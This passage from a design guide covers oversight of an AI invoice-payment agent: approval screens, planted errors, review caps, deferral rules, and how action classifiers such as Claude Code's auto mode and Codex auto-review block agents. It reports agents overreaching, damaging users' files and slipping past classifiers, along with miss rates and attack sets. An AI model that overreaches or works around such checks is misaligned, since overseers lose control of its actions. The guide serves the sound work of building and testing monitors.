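*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and problems with the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts a session. In 31, the prompt didn't give enough information. For example, a command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line.

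The equivalent for the invoice agent would be "Approve payment of $4,950?" with two buttons. A better screen would show that the last 14 payments to this supplier went to a different account and that the request to change the account came by email yesterday. It would prompt the reviewer to phone the supplier and enter the name of the person who confirmed the change. A reviewer can't do that by reflex, but one in a hurry could still make up a name.

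Laboratory results suggest that changing the question may not be enough. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people chose the item that looked most like the target, instead of saying whether there was a target. The extra misses disappeared, but they returned when other researchers added a second question about whether the chosen item really was the target. Asking reviewers "What looks most suspicious here?" may therefore stop helping as soon as they have to decide whether to approve. Making people wait before they could answer didn't eliminate the effect either.

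Agents can also ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. For a disputed invoice, the agent might propose to pay $3,100 for the goods the warehouse confirms and reject the rest. The accounts manager then makes one decision that needs some thought, rather than approving a dozen emails and record searches. The payment software has to check that the payee, account and amount match the approved plan, or the approval will cover actions nobody saw.

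### Planted test cases

The company can measure the catch rate by planting known errors in the review queue. If it plants two a day, it will have 100 results after 50 working days, and the reviews will cost $600. If reviewers stop 80 of the 100, the true catch rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The planted cases should be copies of real past errors, because obvious errors would make the measured catch rate too high. The payment software must block the planted cases even if a reviewer approves them, and the company should leave them out of its error counts.

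Planted cases may also improve the catch rate. Becker and colleagues had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. When they added 50 trials that contained the letter, with feedback after each, the students found more of the targets in the ordinary trials without making more false alarms. In a second experiment with two targets, detection improved mostly for the one the researchers planted more often. Planting duplicate invoices may therefore do little to help a reviewer spot a forged bank account.

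Many countries require a similar system at airports, where software inserts pictures of weapons into scans of real bags. Other evidence is less favourable. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases were no better than having two people read each scan.

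Caruso and colleagues found that people became even more likely to answer "absent" when they learned the result of every trial, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. The company should therefore tell reviewers how they did on planted errors but not congratulate them on each correct approval.

I would start with the changed bank details. Planting one fraud a week would cost $6 a week and raise frauds from about one in 625 of the cases the reviewer sees to one in 25.

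### A cap on the queue

If a reviewer can check ten invoices an hour, the agent's 65 escalations a day (25 from the hard limits and 40 from the case threshold) fill most of one person's workday. If the agent escalates more invoices than that, some will wait or the reviewer will rush.

*From Sentiment to Signal*, a 2026 paper on warning systems for intensive care, proposes that designers agree on an alert budget with staff before setting a threshold. In its example, a model scores 20 patients six times a day and raises an alert on 5% of the scores, or six a day. If 20% of alerts are useful, about five of the six are not. Staff who will accept only two a day need an alert rate of no more than 1.7%. They might also insist that at least one alert in three is useful. On the invented day, one in eight of the invoices that score above 5% is wrong, and one in five of those that score above 8%, so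 accounts staff who held to the same standard would need a much higher threshold or a better score.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates what happens without a cap. Its reviewer is perfect for the first 25 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. When the system escalated everything, 57% of the dangerous actions got through, compared with 42% when it escalated 64% of actions. This result follows directly from the assumed fatigue, so it shows that more review can be worse, but not where real reviewers reach that point.

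A fixed cap is simple, but the threshold can also rise gradually with the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) prove in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* that the best rule escalates when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay it adds. Suppose 20 invoices are already waiting and each hour of waiting costs 50 cents per invoice. If the next invoice is escalated, it will wait two hours, which costs $1, and delay perhaps 30 later invoices by six minutes each, which costs another $1.50. With a catch rate of 80%, the threshold rises from 6.3% to ($6 + $2.50) ÷ $96, or 8.9%.

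In their tests on medical questions, ignoring the queue did no harm while the expert kept up, but it hurt results once cases piled up. They assume that experts never make mistakes, so their rule doesn't account for fatigue. When the queue is full, their system uses the AI's answer. That may be acceptable for an invoice just above the case threshold, but one that breaches a hard limit should wait until someone has time to review it, even if the company has to pay a late fee.

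### Learning to defer

A reviewer's catch rate can differ greatly between kinds of error, and a single overall rate hides this. Suppose the accounts reviewer stops 90% of duplicate payments, because the screen shows both invoices, but only 20% of payments with one wrong digit in the account number. The threshold should then be 5.6% for suspected duplicates and 25% for suspected wrong digits. The software check of account numbers described earlier is a better remedy for wrong digits.

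Learning to defer is a family of methods that find such differences from data. The training set needs the correct answer, the AI's answer and the human's answer for each past case. A gate then learns to assign each new case to whichever of the two is less likely to get it wrong. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, write the quantity to minimise as the average over all cases of:

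g × (1 if the AI is wrong) + (1 − g) × (1 if the human is wrong)

Here g is the probability that the gate gives the case to the agent. If the agent is wrong on 9% of foreign-currency invoices and the reviewer on 8%, this formula sends them to the reviewer, but it leaves out the cost of the review. The formula for reviewers who decide afresh requires the reviewer to be at least five percentage points better, so the agent should keep these invoices. If the reviewer is wrong on only 2% of scans and the agent on 9%, scans should go to the reviewer. The agent's confidence is the same for both types, so a rule based on confidence alone couldn't separate them.

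Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule differently in *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents*. They limit how often an agent goes without help that would have improved its work, and prove that the agent can stay within that limit with the fewest requests by asking whenever the chance that help would improve the result reaches a threshold. For a reviewer who only approves or stops payments, that chance is e × c, and the invoice agent's costs set the threshold at 5%. The agent should therefore escalate a payment with a 9% chance of being a duplicate (0.09 × 0.9 = 8.1%), but not one with a 15% chance of a wrong digit (0.15 × 0.2 = 3%).

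Kiyani and colleagues tested scores that are updated during use to estimate this chance, on four tasks with three models each. In all 12 combinations, the best score led to fewer requests for help than the model's own judgment at the same rate of missed help. The help came from additional data, database queries and a stronger model, which don't tire as human reviewers do. Like the company's random audit, the method also includes a small random share of the cases that look safe, and requests help with them.

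Zhang and colleagues account for fatigue by basing the gate's decisions partly on how many cases the person has already handled. Their method was more accurate than four earlier ones on four sets of images, whatever share of the work the AI did. But they simulated the human reviewers, whose accuracy rose briefly, then fell and never recovered within a session. The result shows that a gate can exploit this pattern, but real reviewers may not follow it.

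The invoice company has too little data for most of this. Its reviewers see about five errors a day, so collecting 20 examples of each of ten kinds would take 40 working days. It would do better to start with two or three broad kinds, such as duplicates, wrong amounts and wrong accounts, and use planted cases to measure a catch rate for each.

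## Combining the rules and testing them before use

The invoice company's rules can each work alone and still fail in combination. The case threshold might release a payment that a hard limit should have stopped, or one broken template might set off three alarms at once. The designer therefore has to decide which rule applies first and what each one triggers, then test the whole system before it handles money.

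### Either check, or both

Two automatic checks miss fewer errors than one if either can stop a payment, but they also raise more false alarms. Requiring both to flag a payment before stopping it, as in the earlier example of a second check on flagged actions, reduces false alarms but lets more errors through.

The invoice agent's hard limits and its case threshold can each stop a payment. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier approves actions in the user's place, combines the two arrangements.

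### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes three tiers. The first lets through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and actions the user has allowed in advance. The second lets through edits to files inside the project, which a programmer can inspect and undo later. The third sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier.

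The classifier has two stages. A fast filter gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err towards blocking. If the filter flags the material, the model reads it again and reasons before giving a verdict. This slower check can release what the filter flagged, but it does not review what the filter let through.

| | Benign actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
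|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and slower check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check clears about 95% of the benign actions that the filter flags and about 11% of the overreaching ones. If one action in 1,000 overreaches, the slower check prevents about 810 false blocks in 10,000 actions and lets through one more overreaching action. At that rate, the check is worth having unless one overreaching action does more harm than about 800 false blocks.

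In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the shared history. An accounts manager who emails "please sort out this supplier" has not approved a new bank account.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so those explanations can't influence its decision and commands hidden in a web page don't reach it directly. Adding the explanations and results made the classifier worse at catching overreach. A second check on the invoice agent should likewise compare the payment with the order and the supplier file, without using the agent's reasons for paying.

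Fixed rules come before the classifier, so a rule that allows every Python command would accidentally let almost any action skip it. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode sets such broad rules aside. The standing approval for the landlord's rent is narrow for the same reason. The documentation also warns that a limit the user states in conversation, such as "don't push", is lost if the software later shortens the conversation and drops that message. For limits that must always hold, Anthropic recommends a written deny rule.

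### What three blocks in a row can detect

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode brings in the user. Users can't change these numbers.

In control-chart terms, the first of these is a run rule. At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a benign action is blocked about once in 250. If each action has an independent chance p of a block, the average number of actions before three blocks in a row is:

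(1/p³ − 1) ÷ (1 − p)

The next table compares both of auto mode's rules with a hypothetical alternative, three blocks among any ten consecutive actions.

| Share of actions blocked | Three in a row | 20 in total | Three among any ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | about 16 million actions | 5,000 | about 450,000 |
| 20% | 155 | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 14 | 40 | 6 |

If blocks were independent, a rule that brings in the user after three blocks in a row would almost never raise a false alarm. But the rule is slow unless about half of all actions are being blocked. When the classifier blocks one action in five, something is clearly wrong, but the rule takes 155 actions on average to bring in the user. The alternative takes 20, and its false alarms would still be extremely rare.

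The total of 20 has the opposite weakness, because even a healthy session reaches it if it lasts long enough. Allowed actions would lower a CUSUM, but they never lower this total. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, avoids this problem by counting denials in a moving window. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts its current turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews.

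Blocks are probably not independent. According to Anthropic's documentation, repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it may block every upload to a company's storage site if it has no record that the site belongs to the company. A blocked agent is also likely to try something similar next. If the overall rate of false blocks is still 0.4%, but each one gives the next action a 50% chance of another, three in a row happen about every 2,000 actions instead of every 16 million.

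The rule is therefore best at detecting a cause that persists. It can't distinguish a classifier that lacks information from an agent that keeps pursuing something forbidden, so a person has to read the reasons for the blocks.

The invoice company should count its payment software's refusals both per invoice and across invoices. If the software refuses the same invoice three times, the agent should hand that invoice to a person, since the repeated refusals suggest a problem with it. Three refusals among ten different invoices suggest a wider fault, such as a damaged supplier file, so the agent should pause all payments. Auto mode originally ended an unattended session when it reached its limits, but now it only blocks the action and lets the agent keep working. Continuing is reasonable if the remaining work is unrelated to the blocked action and somebody is told about the blocks.

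### Interruption rates in other products

Cursor, which makes a programming tool, uses a similar order in its *Auto-review Run Mode*. The mode runs pre-approved actions immediately, runs some others inside a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do), and sends the rest to a classifier. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption. If every block interrupted the user and blocks were independent, 7% would mean fewer than two reviewed actions per chat. More likely, the agent usually finds another way to proceed after a block, and the blocks cluster in a few chats.

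*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and a reviewing model checked the other 720. It denied seven. Codex then found a safer route in four cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

Cursor's 4% and OpenAI's seven denials include actions that the reviewer was right to stop, so they aren't directly comparable with auto mode's 0.4%, which counts only benign actions. A low interruption rate also doesn't show that a system is safe, since a classifier that allowed everything would never interrupt anyone.

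### Matching the response to the signal

The cheapest response that deals with the problem is usually the right one.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| A missing fact, a breached hard limit or a risk above the case threshold | Ask a person about this invoice |
| One refusal by the payment software | Retry by a safer route, without working around the refusal |
| Repeated refusals | Hand over the invoice, or pause payments if several invoices are affected |
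| A process alarm | Raise the audit rate and narrow the agent's permissions |
| A confirmed rise in errors | Stop the current version of the agent |

The rules also need to cover checks that fail to return a result. Auto mode denies an action when its classifier fails to return a verdict, but it doesn't count every such failure as a block. The invoice agent should do the same when the sanctions list is offline, because an outage isn't evidence that the agent's performance has worsened.

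Manufacturers have long written down when to tighten inspection and when to stop, so nobody has to argue about the response while losses mount. The US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989) starts with normal inspection of each batch. Inspectors switch to tightened inspection as soon as two batches fail within a run of five, and return to normal after five in a row pass. If five batches in total fail during a tightened period, sampling stops until the supplier has corrected the cause, then resumes at the tightened level.

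After a process alarm, the invoice company could audit 150 payments a day instead of 50 for five working days. This costs an extra $3,000 and gives 750 results, with about 15 errors if the agent is in its usual state and 37 or 38 if it has degraded. If the company treats 25 or more errors as confirmation, it will be wrong about 1% of the time in either state. It can act as soon as the 25th error appears, which takes a little over three days on average at a 5% error rate. Meanwhile, the agent can prepare payments but hold any that aren't due yet.

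The extra audits raise the cost of a false alarm from $1,000 to $4,000. The yearly total in the earlier comparison becomes $47,100 at h = 3, $38,500 at h = 4 and $41,700 at h = 5, so the alarm limit h should be 4 instead of 3.

After stopping the agent, the company should go back to the last version that met its target, or have people pay the urgent invoices until it has a working version. Having people review everything would mean a thousand reviews a day, which would take about 100 hours.

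The staff also need to know where to look first after an alarm. *Shewhart Control Charts in Phase I*, a textbook chapter, recommends an out-of-control action plan, which lists the causes found during the baseline period and the response to each. In its example, a factory that made electrical coils traced unusual measurements to poor materials from a new vendor, the wrong die and an incorrect oven temperature, but found no cause for one unusual point. Staff would then check the three known causes when the chart next raised an alarm. The invoice company's list might start with a recent software update, a new supplier template and an expired password.

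Some alarms require no change to the agent. NIST's *Remedial actions* lists chance, a measurement glitch and a data-recording error as possible causes. After an alarm, the company should therefore first confirm that the audited errors were real. Bzik (2024) points out that one fault can affect several measures at once. If a new template raises the escalation rate, the number of corrections and the audited errors, the company should open one investigation instead of three.

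### Testing with past and live cases

The company can start by replaying past invoices with the payment tool disconnected. Cursor built its replay set from about 12 hours of its own developers' sessions, which gave 6,122 labelled actions after it removed common duplicates. Removing duplicates gives unusual actions a larger share of the set, but it also means the set's error rates don't apply to an ordinary day. Gomes and McPeak also had to update the labels whenever the policy changed.

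Past approvals are poor labels for safety because users approve nearly everything. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This shows that the reviewer rarely blocks requests that users would approve, but it is weak evidence that the approved actions were safe.

Some cases should run many times. Gomes and McPeak found that when the classifier allowed a case six times and blocked it four times, the policy or prompt was usually unclear. A few repeats are weak evidence, though. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong code, and 20 repeats could show only that the rate of changed verdicts was below about 16%.

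The next step is to run the agent in shadow mode, where it decides what to do with live invoices but clerks make the payments. In about a week, the agent will have chosen to make 5,000 payments without escalating them. Someone should check every disagreement with the clerks and a random sample of agreements, because the agent and the clerks can make the same mistake. The company might accept the agent if no more than 120 of the 5,000 are wrong. An agent with a 2% error rate would pass about 98% of the time, and one with a 3% error rate would pass less than 1% of the time.

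A shadow run can't show what happens after the agent acts, such as how it responds to a refusal or a supplier's reply. The company should therefore begin live use with a few low-value payments.

### Planting errors and testing the alarm

Serious errors are too rare for replay or a shadow run to contain many, so the company has to plant some. For hard limits, the software has to stop every breach. A few well-chosen cases per rule are enough, because the software gives the same result every time. The tests should include a payment of exactly $10,000, a payment of $10,000.01, an account number with one wrong digit, and a blank bank field.

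For checks that rely on a model's judgment, the miss rate depends heavily on the cases used to test them. Auto mode missed 17% of the real overreaching actions, 5.7% of the synthetic data leaks, and 11% of the commands in the study of 1,053 testers. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring the Permission Gate* that its miss rate was 81% on deliberately ambiguous tasks, partly because many of the actions were file edits, which skip the classifier. When a vendor advertises a miss rate, a company should therefore ask which cases it was measured on.

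Designers will use the failures they find to improve the agent, so some planted cases must be kept from them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks on auto mode and withheld another. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

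The process alarm also needs testing. The company can add invented errors to a copy of its audit record until 5% of the results are wrong, then run the chart on those results in many random orders. At h = 4, the chart should raise an alarm after about 206 audits on average. The company should also set off one unannounced practice alarm to see whether the accounts manager or the deputy responds.

### How many cases are enough

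The test report should give false alarms and misses separately, with the number of cases behind each. When bad actions are rare, a single accuracy figure can make a useless check look good.

Auto mode's 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that the usual margins of error are too narrow for small tests, and recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval for nine misses in 52 is about 9% to 30%. The usual formula gives 7% to 28%, and for a test with no misses it gives a margin of zero, as if the result were certain. The false-block rate of 0.4% is much more precise because it is based on 10,000 actions, which gives a range of only about 0.3% to 0.5%.

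In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases and warns against running statistical tests on a language model's raw verdicts, even if the model usually agrees with people. If a model labels the company's test results, those labels need to be corrected with a random human audit, just as a model's verdicts on daily payments do.

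The designer can also work backwards from the claim the company wants to make. These are the numbers of planted errors needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a miss rate is below a target:

| Misses in the test | Below 5% | Below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 cases | 299 cases |
| 1 | 93 cases | 473 cases |
| 2 | 124 cases | 628 cases |

The table assumes independent cases, so 300 forged invoices made from ten templates may give little more evidence than ten cases would.

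### The invoice agent's specification

The accounts manager is responsible for the rules below, and a deputy covers absences. Most signs of failure come from outside the part that is failing. For example, the audit can reveal problems with the case threshold, and suppliers' complaints can reveal problems with the audit.

| Part | Rule and response | Signs that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The agent may match invoices, ask questions and pay known suppliers. Software blocks changes to bank details and payments to sanctioned firms. Anything not listed goes to a person. | The log contains an action outside the list. |
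| Hard limits | A person decides on new payees, changed or missing bank details, payments above $10,000, and invoices over five times the supplier's largest in the past year. Weekly limits per payee and a daily cap also apply. New bank details require a phone call to a number already on file. | Payments cluster just below a limit, or standing approvals cover more and more of them. |
| Questions | The agent asks for a fact it can't find before taking any action that depends on it. | The audit finds payments based on guesses. |
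| Case threshold | Escalate when chance of error × catch rate × likely loss is above $6. The likely loss is $20 plus 2% of the amount. With a catch rate of 80%, the threshold for a $5,000 invoice is 6.3%. If many invoices share a new layout, review one first. | Escalated invoices are wrong hardly more often than executed ones, or escalations jump or vanish after an update. |
| Human review | Reviewers handle up to 65 escalations a day. The company also plants two ordinary errors a day and one fraud a week. If the queue is full, invoices that breach a hard limit wait. | Reviewers stop fewer than 70 of the last 100 planted errors, or the queue keeps growing. |
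| Repeated refusals | After three on one invoice, hand it over. After three among ten different invoices, pause payments. | Pauses keep having the same harmless cause. |
| Audit | Check 50 random payments a day. The auditor works out the right payee and amount before seeing what the agent paid. | A week passes without an error, or suppliers report more errors than the audit predicts. |
| Process alarm | Add 0.916 for a wrong payment and subtract 0.031 for a correct one, never going below zero. At 4, audit 150 payments a day for five days and hold payments that aren't due. | Three alarms in a quarter have no cause that anyone can find, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. |
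| Stopping | At 25 errors in those 750 audits, return to the last good version. People pay urgent invoices if there isn't one. | In a practice run, nobody responds or the old version no longer works. |
| Updates | Repeat the tests after a new model or tool. Restart the CUSUM at 2 and audit 150 payments a day for 20 working days. | The log shows a version that nobody tested. |

On an ordinary day, the reviews, audits and planted errors cost about $580 to $700, on top of the $2,400 lost to wrong payments.
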